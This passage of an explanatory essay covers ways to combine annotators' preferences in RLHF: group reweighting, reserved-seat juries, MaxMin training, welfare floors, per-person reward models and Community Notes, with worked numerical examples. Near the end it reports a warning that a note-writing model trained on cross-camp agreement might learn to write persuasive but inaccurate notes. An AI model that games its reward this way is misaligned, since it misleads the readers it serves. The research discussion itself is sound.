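However, separate weights need much more data. Huang and colleagues found that many of the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref belonged to people who had labelled very few comparisons, so those scores reflected a lack of data more than a lack of skill. Splitting labels by field makes the shortage worse. Forty test questions spread evenly across eight fields give only five per field, and an annotator who gets four of those five right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 38% to 96%.

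## The case for giving groups a guaranteed weight

Reliability weights don't help a developer whose annotators are all careful but come mostly from one part of society. If 80% of them belong to group A and 20% to group B, and everyone gives the same number of labels, pooled training gives A four-fifths of the influence. The developer might want to change that because the pool doesn't match the people the model will serve, or, even if it does match, because it thinks B needs more protection than its numbers provide. In the first case the correction is complete once the shares match, but in the second someone has to decide how much protection is enough.

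### Correcting an unrepresentative pool

Suppose an answer is worth 1 to each member of A and −3 to each member of B, compared with an alternative worth 0 to everyone. The pooled average is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-3) = +0.2$, so the answer scores higher than the alternative.

Now suppose the model's users are half A and half B. The developer can weight each label by its group's share of the users divided by its share of the pool, which is $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ for A and $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ for B. The average becomes

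$$0.8 \times 0.625 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2.5 \times (-3) = -1,$$

and the developer rejects the answer. A rule that protects the worst-off group also rejects it, since B gets −3 from the answer and 0 from the alternative.

The two rules give the same result here only because of the numbers in this example. If B lost only 0.5 from the answer, the half-and-half average would be $+0.25$ and the answer would pass, but the worst-off rule would still reject it. If the users really were 80% A, there would be nothing to correct and the average would stay at $+0.2$. The worst-off rule would still reject the answer, even if B made up only one user in a thousand.

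Reweighted labels still understate strong feelings, as pooled labels do. Under the Bradley–Terry model, members of A choose the answer 73% of the time and members of B 5% of the time. The answer has a lower average reward than the alternative once B has more than 25% of the weight, but it still gets a majority of the labels until B has 34%. If B made up 30% of the users, a perfectly representative set of labels would therefore favour the answer that is worse on average.

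Reweighting also makes estimates less precise. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. For 100 labels in the example it is $100^2/156.25 = 64$, so 1,000 weighted labels estimate the average about as precisely as 640 unweighted ones from a balanced pool. If B supplied only 5% of the labels, the effective sample size would fall to 19% of the actual number. In the original example, a careless label from B also distorts the average four times as much as one from A. Hiring more people from B avoids both problems, so reweighting makes most sense for data that a developer already has.

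The developer must also choose which population to match. Current users are one option, but they may be 80% A because members of B tried the chatbot and left when it served them badly.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) objects to pooling because a preference's influence grows with its frequency in the data, which puts minorities at a disadvantage even when their labels are consistent. In a controlled test, learning rewards separately for each preference group narrowed the gaps between groups and raised accuracy. However, equal votes also give groups influence in proportion to their numbers. This is unfair only if the pool is unrepresentative or if groups, as well as people, are entitled to a certain amount of influence.

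### Juries with reserved seats

One argument for such a claim is that some groups have more at stake. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, applied it to software that detects toxic online comments. Women and Black people are common targets of online harassment, so a developer might want them at the centre of the decision whatever their share of the annotators. Gordon and colleagues let the developer specify a jury, for example six men and six women, split evenly between White, Hispanic, Black, and Asian American and Pacific Islander jurors. The system then classifies a comment in four steps:

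1. It draws annotators at random from the dataset to fill the seats.
2. It predicts how each of them would rate the comment, using a model trained on every annotator's own labels.
3. It averages the twelve predictions.
4. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and takes the median of their averages.

Each seat is reserved for a group, but jurors vote as individuals, so two Black jurors can disagree. The jury's make-up can also depend on the comment, with seats for religious groups when the comment is about religion.

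Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for the system. Their juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people, and they changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The system's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everybody.

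The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury affects the verdicts, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, because there is no ground truth for offensiveness. Multiplying a group's share by 31.5 also multiplies each member's influence by about as much. If the dataset contains only a few non-binary annotators, their views are used to represent the whole group, and the result loses precision as it does with reweighting, in this case severely.

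### Training for the worst-off group

Reserved seats still leave the developer to decide how many seats each group gets. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, avoided choosing a number by always putting the worst-off group first. Their objective for a policy $\pi$ is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

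where $r_u$ is the reward function of group $u$ and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the policy in that group's favour.

The method only needs to know which labels came from the same annotator, so it doesn't require demographic data. It assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, refits each group's model to its members' labels, and repeats until the groups stop changing. In a test with 60 annotators of two kinds, simulated by GPT-4, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

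Chakraborty and colleagues also measured how badly a single pooled reward model serves a minority. The last column of this table weights the two groups by their shares of the annotators.

| Majority : minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Accuracy across the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
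| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority ten to one, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin flip would. A developer that checked only overall accuracy on its own pool would miss this, because overall accuracy is almost the same as when the groups are equal in size.

With one pair of groups, a chatbot trained on the ten-to-one pool beat the starting model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The MaxMin version won 57.5% and 60%, respectively. The majority seemed to lose nothing, though GPT-4 judged the comparisons and the test used only 50 prompts.

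Both groups can gain like this only when their wishes are compatible. In a smaller experiment with the older GPT-2 model, 80% of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and didn't care about length, while 20% wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. The pooled model wrote long positive reviews, while MaxMin training produced short positive ones, which suited both groups. No such compromise is possible when one group likes a particular answer and the other hates it.

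Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, brought the same idea to DPO. Let $L_g(\pi)$ be the loss on group $g$'s labels, which is lower when the model predicts the group's choices better. They minimise the largest of these losses:

$$\min_\pi \max_g L_g(\pi) = \min_\pi \max_\alpha \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\pi),$$

where the weights $\alpha_g$ are positive and add up to one. Training multiplies each group's weight by an amount that grows with its loss, rescales the weights, and then updates the model. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.4. With a step size of one, the weights become 0.62 and 0.38 after one round, and 0.73 and 0.27 after two if the losses don't change. The shift continues until the losses even out or the model can't reduce the larger one any further.

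They tested a variant of the method on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. The two countries with the worst initial results, apparently Egypt and Japan, had 570 and 712 questions in the data, more than India's 376 or China's 309. Weighting countries in inverse proportion to their number of questions would therefore have favoured the wrong ones. A group with plenty of data can still fare badly because the pretrained model predicts its views poorly.

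This experiment tests conflict between groups less than it appears to, because the prompts named the country and the model could learn one answer for Nigeria and another for Japan. Training on one country's preferences could come at the expense of another's, but the model never had to give them all the same answer. Ramesh and colleagues also treated each country's most popular option as its preference, so a country split 40–35–25 counted as unanimous. They recognise that the worst-case objective can be too cautious and propose blending it with the average, but leave open how much weight to give each.

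### What later work found

Training for the worst-off group is a form of group weighting. *MPO* (2025) shows that MaxMin training generalises the ordinary method of maximising a weighted sum of rewards. MaxMin uses the weights that make the best achievable sum as low as possible. In the running example, any weight above 25% on B would lead the developer to reject the answer, as the worst-off rule does.

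Later experiments have been less encouraging. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin training produced responses that scored worse for the minority as the minority's share of the data shrank. MaxMin still gives the minority priority, but the developer has fewer labels from which to learn what the minority wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* proposes learning features that all the groups share, so that the majority's labels also help to fit the minority's reward model.

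*APPA* (2026) compared ways of combining group rewards on survey opinions from different countries and from groups within the United States. Training on the lowest group reward gave fairly even results, but on the country data both the lowest group score and the average were lower than with a method that adjusted the weights gradually. That method raised the lowest country score from 0.66–0.72 in the untrained models to 0.81–0.84. Always training on the lowest group may fail to raise the minimum because each update ignores what the model could learn from the other groups' data. Evenness alone is also a poor measure of protection, because results are perfectly even when every group does equally badly.

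### Welfare floors

Even with perfect data, the worst-off rule can be very costly. It would give up any gain to A, however large, to spare B a small loss. A welfare floor is more moderate. The developer sets a minimum for each person or group and chooses the model with the highest average among those that meet every minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues work this out for the model of welfare in which $U_n$ is how much better person $n$ fares than they would with coin flips. If $w_n$ is the person's ordinary weight and $b_n$ their floor, the problem is

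$$\max \sum_n w_n U_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_n \ge b_n \text{ for every } n.$$

They prove that the solution also maximises

$$\sum_n (w_n + \eta_n)\, U_n,$$

where $\eta_n$ is zero or positive, and is zero for everyone who ends up above their floor. A floor therefore works as extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below it. The developer chooses the minimum, and the mathematics determines the weight.

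Suppose the running example has a second, equally common question. Members of A value its first answer 3 more than its second, while members of B value the first answer 1 less than the second. The model with the highest average gives the first answer to both questions.

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.60 |
| Floor of 0 for B | +0.67 | 0 | +0.53 |

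To bring B up to zero, the model gives the first answer to the original question only a third of the time. B's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.267 while A's stays at 0.8, so B's share of the total goes from 20% to 25%. At that share, the two answers to the original question score equally, so the model can mix them. The extra weight of 0.067 is also the rate at which the average falls as B's minimum rises, so raising the minimum by 0.1 lowers the average by $0.067 \times 0.1$, or about 0.007.

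If there were only the first question, a floor of zero for both groups would force the model to flip a coin, since anything better for A would be worse for B. Floors on total welfare leave more room for compromise when groups care most about different questions, because the model can side with A on one and lean towards B on another.

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several floors. One ensures that nobody does worse than under coin flips, and another that nobody does worse than under a lottery that follows a random annotator's choice. A third ensures that nobody loses more than a set fraction of the most they could gain. The strictest floor is the highest level that everyone can reach at once. Using it amounts to applying the worst-off rule and breaking ties between models by the average.

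Wojtowicz and colleagues tried floors on the same 2,387 chatbot annotators. Every other rule they tested left some of these people worse off than deciding by coin flip would have. The people harmed were those whose preferences, on balance, opposed the model's choices. The researchers identify them as individuals and don't break the harm down by nationality or any other group.

Floors prevented harm worse than the chosen level, but the average fell further as the floor rose towards zero. The researchers don't give a single figure for this loss, so it is hard to say whether it was small. For comparison, the lottery's average was 26% below the best achievable on the same data. Most of the loss from the floors came from a small number of people with very unusual preferences.

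When the researchers left one of these people out of the data, that person's floor disappeared and everyone else did better. This gives a developer who wants a high average a reason not to recruit people who would need the floor, which can't protect anyone who isn't recruited.

Some of those unusual preferences may also be errors. The researchers fitted each annotator's preferences to 57 comparisons on average, and the fitted preferences predicted 74.5% of the annotator's other choices. If each of the 2,387 people has a floor, the floors that affect the result will tend to be those of people with the most extreme estimates, including some who labelled carelessly. Group floors reduce this problem because individual errors partly cancel out. They can also protect users who resemble a group's annotators but never labelled anything. But a group's average can stay above its floor while some members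 fall far below it.

### Whether labels can show who is worst off

Shirali and colleagues raise a more basic objection to protecting the worst-off. Comparisons reveal only the gaps between a person's rewards for different answers. In the running example, with X as the answer and Y as the alternative, A's rewards are 1 for X and 0 for Y, and B's are −3 and 0. The worst-off rule chooses Y, because its lowest reward is 0 and X's is −3. Adding 10 to both of B's rewards makes them 7 and 10. B's members would give the same labels as before, but the lowest reward is now 1 for X and 0 for Y, so the rule chooses X. X's average reward is 0.2 higher than Y's in both cases.

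Their Proposition 3.1 generalises this. Suppose a rule $f$ scores each answer using $r$, the list of rewards that different types of people get from that answer. The rule is well defined only if it ranks the answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data.

1. Adding a constant $c_u$ to all of type $u$'s rewards changes none of the gaps, so it changes none of the labels. The ranking must survive any such shift.
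2. Since a shift can move the starting point anywhere, only the difference between two answers' rewards can matter. That gives $f(r_2 + c) - f(r_1 + c) = \psi(r_2 - r_1)$ for some function $\psi$.
3. It follows that $\psi(r + \Delta) = \psi(r) + \psi(\Delta)$. Under mild conditions, such as continuity, only weighted sums have this property.

The proposition rules out both the worst-off rule and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards together. Shirali and colleagues consider the equally weighted average the natural choice among the remaining rules.

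They also show that the average can protect a small minority without giving it extra weight. In their example, 90% of people value an answer just 0.5 more than the alternative, and 10% find it so offensive that they value it 10.5 less. Pooled training favours the answer, which gets 56% of the labels, but its average value relative to the alternative is $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 10.5 = -0.6$. Some of the demand for group protection may arise because pooled training doesn't account for how strongly people feel. A developer who could measure the average properly would need less additional protection for groups.

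The simplest reply from defenders of group protection is that the proposition permits unequal weights. If the developer gives B 30% of the weight, the weighted sum rejects answer X no matter how B's rewards shift. The objection therefore applies to the worst-off rule but not to a fixed group weight. Shirali and colleagues think unequal weights need a strong justification, but they accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight to address inequality.

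A developer can also measure everyone's gains from a common reference point. If Y is the reference, B's gain from X is −3, and adding a constant to all of B's rewards doesn't change it because the constant cancels. Wojtowicz and colleagues use coin flips to do this in their floors. Such rules use people's rewards for more than one answer, and Shirali and colleagues note that their proposition doesn't cover rules of that kind, such as the Borda count.

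But the choice of reference can decide the result. Suppose the reference is a third answer that A values at 0 and B at −6. Relative to this reference, X gives A and B gains of 1 and 3, while Y gives them 0 and 6. X wins because its minimum gain is higher. A developer could make almost any answer look acceptable to B by choosing a reference that B detests, so the choice of reference must itself be justified. Coin flips are at least hard to manipulate in this way once the developer has fixed the questions and the pairs of answers.

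MaxMin training compares the groups' reward scores directly, so unless the developer gives the reward models a common zero, a group may look worst off only because its reward model's scores start lower. The method of Ramesh and colleagues avoids this because its losses depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. But a group can also have a high loss because its members are indifferent. If they choose at random, no model can bring their average logistic loss below 0.69, while the loss for a group that picks the same answer 95% of the time can fall to 0.20. Training would keep adding weight to the indifferent group even though no model could serve it better.

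The most direct reply is to collect data that includes a zero. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, instead of choosing the best. For 79% of the 107 prompts, two or more of the responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three people who judged them. A developer could use such judgments to look for answers that few people in any group find unacceptable. People may still apply different standards for "acceptable", so comparisons between groups are imperfect. The study was small, but it suggests that asking only for the best response often hides another that most people would accept.

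### Who chooses the groups

A group guarantee protects only the groups somebody has defined. Suppose the users in the running example differ by religion, with 80% in A and 20% in B, but the developer groups them by age. If each age group is also 80% A and 20% B, the answer is worth $+0.2$ on average to every age group. No age group loses, so even the strictest protection for age groups allows the answer.

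Official categories come with population figures, but they can hide differences within a group. Chua and colleagues describe this problem in Malaysia, where the usual ethnic categories are Malay, Chinese, Indian and Other. These categories grew out of the country's history and still matter in schools, work and language policy. "Other" includes many different indigenous peoples in Peninsular Malaysia, Sabah and Sarawak, so a guaranteed weight for it would protect only the average feedback of communities that may have little in common.

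Views in Malaysia also divide by region. In a 2024 survey of young people that Chua and colleagues cite, 49% wanted to keep special privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples), and 48% wanted equal treatment regardless of race or religion. Support for the privileges was 73% among Malay respondents, but 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. The choice of label affects whose losses a developer can see, so a developer who gave weights by ethnicity alone could miss the regional divide.

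If every group has equal weight, the result also depends on how many groups there are. When one of three groups splits in two, its members' share of the weight rises from a third to half, because they now make up two of four groups. Weights based on population avoid this, but they give small groups no more weight than their share of the population. Under the worst-off rule, splitting a group can make the rule stricter but never looser, because a group's average is never lower than that of its worst-off part.

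People also belong to several groups at once. Five traits with four categories each make 1,024 combinations, so even a pool of 2,387 annotators would average only two or three people per combination, and many combinations would be empty. Survey researchers usually adjust one trait at a time instead, using a method called raking. They weight the sample to match the population by age, then by region, and repeat until both match. Raking needs far less data, but it can get the shares of women and of rural people right while leaving rural women badly underrepresented.

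Floors handle overlapping groups more easily, because each group's floor is a separate condition. In the group version that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe, a person's weight becomes

$$w_n\Big(1 + \sum_{G \ni n} \eta_G\Big),$$

where the sum covers the groups that the person belongs to. Someone in two protected groups with $\eta$ of 0.2 and 0.3 would count 1.5 times as much as usual. Floors no higher than the coin-flip level are always possible to meet, but with higher ones each new group makes it more likely that no model can satisfy them all.

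Chakraborty and colleagues find groups from people's choices, which avoids official categories. But the developer still has to decide how many groups to look for, and the results may not match any community that could recognise itself or object to its treatment. The method also doesn't distinguish groups that deserve protection from those that don't. If a tenth of annotators liked answers that insult the user, clustering would easily find them, and the worst-off rule would protect them just as it protects a religious minority.

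Researchers in this area mostly leave the choice of groups to others. Gordon and colleagues leave it to whoever runs the system, and argue that juries are progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". Their software can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision. This helps an honest moderator see how easily a verdict could change, but it would be equally useful to someone who wanted to pack the jury. Wojtowicz and colleagues warn that weights and floors concentrate power in whoever sets them. A developer who chooses the annotators for pooled training has similar power, but it is less visible.

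Whether a developer should use group weights may depend on what it hired annotators to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, considers a pool with a majority and a minority who have very different preferences. If annotators are there to apply the company's own standards, Coyne sees little reason to adjust for group membership. There may be good reason to adjust if they supply evidence, such as what a community thinks, or represent the public.

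## The case for modelling each annotator and combining the models openly

Reliability weights and group weights both use identity to decide how much each person counts. A developer can instead use identity only to learn what each person wants, then combine the estimates by a stated rule that gives everyone equal weight. For example, the developer would estimate Ana's preferences from her labels and Ben's from his, and neither would count for more because of a degree or a nationality.

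Let $r_i$ be the reward function that the developer estimates from annotator $i$'s labels. The simplest way to combine $n$ of these functions is to average them:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(x,y).$$

This second step is anonymous because the order of the people does not change the sum. The first step requires knowing which labels came from the same person. If Ana and Ben swapped all their labels, their estimated reward functions would swap too, and $R$ would stay the same. So the whole procedure is anonymous if a ballot means all of one person's labels. It may not be anonymous if the first step also uses facts about people, such as their age. If Ana and Ben swapped labels but kept their ages, the developer would estimate a different link between age and taste, and $R$ could change.

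A developer can also state its rule openly without modelling anyone. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed training losses that correspond to different voting rules. One loss approximates Copeland's method, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. *Differential Voting* proves that this loss is anonymous and neutral. But the loss works from pooled labels, so people who give more labels still have more influence, and the average value of each answer stays hidden. Estimating each person's preferences before combining them solves unequal influence and part of the problem with averages.

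### Predicting ratings from a person's features

Conitzer and colleagues set out one version of this approach, which runs as follows:

1. Annotators give feedback in whatever form suits them, such as a ranking, a score or a written comment. A language model converts it into numerical ratings, taking into account the annotator's features $f_i$.
2. The developer trains a second model, $\psi(x, f, y)$, to predict how a person with features $f$ would rate answer $y$ to prompt $x$. This model no longer needs any feedback from the person.
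3. The developer draws a large sample of feature profiles, $f_1, \dots, f_N$, that represents everyone the AI system will affect.
4. A welfare function $W$, a formula that turns many people's ratings into one score, combines the predictions:
$$\varrho(x,y) = W\big(\psi(x,f_1,y), \dots, \psi(x,f_N,y)\big).$$
5. Reinforcement learning uses $\varrho$ as the reward.

$W$ could be the average rating, the lowest rating or something in between. The developer has to write $W$ down, so other people can see and object to it.

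The profiles in step 3 do not have to belong to annotators. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that feedback always has to generalise from the people who gave it to a wider population. Ordinary training does this by treating annotators as interchangeable, whereas sampling profiles requires the developer to specify that population.

Step 3 also reintroduces group weights. Suppose 20% of the affected population is over 70, but only five of 500 annotators are. In a representative sample, a fifth of the profiles are of people over 70, and the model's predictions for them depend largely on those five annotators. Their labels then have up to twenty times the influence they would have had in the pool, as if the developer had reweighted them. Weighting profiles equally therefore doesn't weight annotators equally. A developer that wants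 to do the latter has to use the annotators' own profiles, which are as unrepresentative as the pool.

### A few shared reward functions

Age and country are crude descriptions of a person's taste. Past choices describe it more directly, but few annotators give enough labels to train a separate reward model for each. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, get around this by learning a small number $B$ of reward functions that everyone shares, plus a short list of weights for each person:

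$$r_i(x,y) = w_{i1}R_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{iB}R_B(x,y).$$

Each person's weights are zero or positive and add up to one. Training fits the functions and the weights together, and it divides each person's total loss by the number of labels they gave. Someone with 200 labels therefore has no more influence on the shared functions than someone with 20.

Suppose there are two functions, one that rewards detail and one that rewards brevity. Answer A scores 4 for detail and 0 for brevity, and answer B scores 1 and 2. Someone who puts weight $w$ on detail and $1-w$ on brevity values A more than B by

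$$3w - 2(1-w) = 5w - 2.$$

| | Weight on detail | Gap in favour of A | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | +2.5 | 92% |
| Ben | 0.2 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Carla | 0.2 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Average | 0.43 | +0.17 | 49% |

The average reward favours A, but a majority vote favours B, and so does pooled training, since B gets 51% of the labels. A developer with a model of each annotator can choose between the average and the majority and explain its choice.

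The trained model may still not give answers in proportion to the combined score. Halpern and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can turn a small gap in reward into a large shift in behaviour. At the optimum, training multiplies the starting model's odds of giving A over B by $e^{k\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap and $k$ is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and $k$ is 10, the gap of 0.17 leads the trained model to give A 84% of the time and B, which Ben and Carla prefer, only 16%.

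For a new person, Dan, the developer keeps the functions fixed and estimates only Dan's weights. Suppose Dan labels four pairs that all have the same score differences as A and B. If Dan picks the detailed answer three times out of four, the best estimate makes $5w-2$ equal to 1.10, so $w$ is 0.62. Two out of four would give 0.40, and four out of four would give 1, the highest value allowed. If Dan's true weight were 0.62, there would still be a 32% chance that Dan picked the detailed answer all four times, and the model would then give brevity no weight for Dan.

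The idea is older than chatbots. In *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) gave each annotator a personal deviation from a common ranking, plus a separate number for any habit of clicking the left or right option whatever it showed. The model could then correct for the habit without discounting the person's taste. When annotators judged the ages of photographed faces, the common ranking wrongly placed a 46-year-old as older than a 51-year-old, but one annotator whose ranking differed widely from it got that pair right.

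### How many labels a new person needs

Bose and colleagues tested how well LoRe predicts the choices of people who took no part in training the shared functions, compared with one pooled reward model for everyone.

| Data | Labels from each new person | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (real people in many countries) | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (real annotators) | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
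| PersonalLLM (simulated people, very diverse tastes) | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |

Ten points from four labels is a large gain, but the model still gets more than a quarter of the PRISM choices wrong. Two earlier personalised methods predicted new PRISM participants' choices less accurately than the pooled model did, at 58.2% and 59.0%. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe's lead fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when the researchers trained both models on 150 labels from each earlier annotator instead of 100, so more data may narrow the gap.

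In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues independently developed nearly the same model. They simulated raters who each liked or disliked thirteen properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model had to learn useful features from the raters' choices. With ten labels from a new rater, it predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices, and thirty were enough for it to adapt well.

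They also added personal weights to a reward model that had learned its features from pooled labels, and this did no better than using no personal weights. A developer who deletes the rater codes before training may therefore be unable to personalise well later, even if new users are willing to supply labels. The codes can be arbitrary, since the method uses nothing else about the raters.

A separate result concerns how to spend a labelling budget. If $m$ raters give $n$ labels each, the bound that Barreto and colleagues derive on the gap between training error and true error depends on

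$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right),$$

where $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the model's error varies from one label to the next for the same person, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much its average error varies between people. More labels from the same people shrink only the first term. With $V_{\text{within}} = 0.09$, $V_{\text{between}} = 0.01$ and a budget of 1,000 labels, ten people giving 100 labels each make the expression 0.00109. A hundred people giving ten each bring it down to 0.00019, and a thousand people giving one each to 0.0001. The bound favours one label per person, but nobody can estimate a person's weights well from one label. Ten or so labels from each of many people looks like a reasonable compromise.

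If people agree, personal models have nothing extra to learn and need more data than a single model to reach the same accuracy, as Barreto and colleagues also show. They motivate personal models with a question that splits people 51 to 49. A single model must either disappoint 49% of users every time or disappoint everyone about half the time, whereas a personal model can disappoint far fewer. For a matter like response length, which affects only the person asking, a developer can use the personal models without combining them. The developer still needs to combine them for decisions that apply to everyone, such as which requests the chatbot refuses.

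### A jury of personal models

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, combines personal reward models by voting. Freedman's concern is that values change, and that an AI system trained on one generation's preferences could hold back the next. The pipeline has three stages:

1. The developer learns shared reward functions and personal weights, as in LoRe.
2. For each request, a language model writes several candidate answers. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
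3. Every so often, the developer collects a small batch of labels from new people, fits their weights to the same shared functions, and adds them to the pool of jurors.

Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, because language models tend to produce near-copies of the same answer, and copies can split a vote. Suppose 16 of 30 jurors want a cautious answer and 14 want a blunt one, but the candidates include two nearly identical cautious answers, which get nine and seven first-choice votes. The blunt answer would win a plurality vote with 14. Instant runoff eliminates the answer with seven votes and transfers them to the other cautious answer, which wins 16 to 14.

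The test used simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with weights on six moral concerns such as care, authority and purity. Juries of 30 voted on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules produced the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When jurors came equally from all three centuries, the rules did so on only one of the three questions. On gender equality and marriage, the 16th-century jury's favourite won most often under plurality and instant runoff, while the 20th-century jury's favourite won most often under Borda and Copeland. The 16th-century jurors agreed with one another most, which probably concentrated their first-place votes on their favourite.

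So the choice of voting rule mattered most when people disagreed most, which is also when a developer has most reason to model them separately. A developer that can predict the ballots can pick the rule that gives the result it wants. Publishing the rule before the vote makes this harder, and keeping the ballots lets an outsider recount them under another rule, which pooled training does not allow. The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. On marriage, the most frequent winner under instant runoff won only 41% of 200 randomly drawn mixed juries.

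### Community Notes

The best-known working system of this general kind doesn't train AI. Community Notes, which began as Birdwatch on Twitter (now X), lets users attach explanatory notes to misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful or not. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm that decides which notes the public sees. It predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

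$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, $i_u$ is the user's leniency, and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness score. The last term multiplies the user's viewpoint $f_u$ by the note's slant $f_n$. The algorithm estimates each user's viewpoint from past ratings, without data on party, age or country.

The fitting procedure penalises large values, five times more heavily for $\mu$, $i_u$ and $i_n$ than for the viewpoint terms. It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever possible, and a note gets a high $i_n$ only if people with different viewpoints rate it helpful. In the published version, a note appears if its $i_n$ is at least 0.40.

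Suppose $\mu$ is 0.3, leniency is zero, and 90% of raters have a viewpoint of $+1$ and 10% of $-1$. A partisan note with $i_n = 0.15$ and $f_n = 0.5$ has a predicted rating of 0.95 from the larger group and −0.05 from the smaller one, for an average of 0.85. A note with $i_n = 0.45$ and no slant has a predicted rating of 0.75 from everybody. Only the second note appears, even though its average is lower.

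In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users, respondents found notes chosen by this kind of algorithm more helpful than notes chosen by simpler rules, such as requiring 84% of raters to approve. The difference was about 3 percentage points among Democrats and about 10 among Republicans.

Community Notes gives raters unequal influence. When one camp has few raters, a rating from that camp can raise or lower a note's score much more. The algorithm also runs twice, and before the second run it drops anyone whose early ratings matched the first run's verdicts less than 66% of the time. Together with a filter on people whose own notes scored badly, this removed about half of the raters. If two users swapped their entire histories, the scores would stay the same, so the system is anonymous in the wide sense. But it uses a person's history for weighting as well as estimation.

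Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed using the same idea to train AI in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a note and calculate the note's expected $i_n$ from those ratings. This expected $i_n$ would be the reward for a language model that writes notes. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback and present it as a research agenda, without training a model. They warn that a model trained this way might settle on a bland, inoffensive style, or learn to write notes that persuade all sides without being accurate.

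Rewarding cross-camp agreement also gives each camp something close to a veto. That works for notes on political posts, where showing no note is an acceptable default, but less well for the college-admissions chatbot. If high-income users mildly dislike reading about the Pell Grant, an answer that explains it would score poorly however much low-income students need it.

### Whose preference is stronger

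Averaging personal reward functions assumes that one unit of reward means the same for everyone. Comparisons alone can't confirm this, because an annotator may choose consistently because of strong preferences or careful reading. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes this assumption by giving everyone's choices the same amount of random noise "for simplicity".

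In the example with two functions, Ana's gap of +2.5 outweighed Ben's and Carla's −1 each. Suppose Ana cares no more than they do but has 40% of their noise. On a common scale, Ana's gap is then +1, and the average falls from +0.17 to −0.33, so B wins. Asking all three the same questions again would not show whether Ana cares more or is less noisy, because it would only measure the same choice probabilities more precisely. Test questions with known answers could help by measuring each person's noise, if people are as careful about taste as about facts.

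LoRe deals with the problem by making each person's weights add up to one, so nobody can have larger weights across the board. This is a kind of equality, but it doesn't allow for the possibility that some people have more at stake. It also hides carelessness. Someone who picks at random between A and B gets a weight of 0.4 on detail, which makes the two answers worth the same, and so looks like a careful person with balanced tastes.

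Freedman's jury avoids common units. The vote uses only each juror's ranking, which doesn't change when all of that juror's weights are multiplied by the same positive number. But a student who can't afford college without a Pell Grant then casts the same ballot as someone who finds the information slightly useful. Much of the case for estimating individual preferences was that pooled labels lose how strong those preferences are, and a ranked vote deliberately discards that information too. Choosing between these treatments takes a moral judgment about how to compare people, and a separate combining step has the advantage of letting others see that judgment.

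### When the model votes for people

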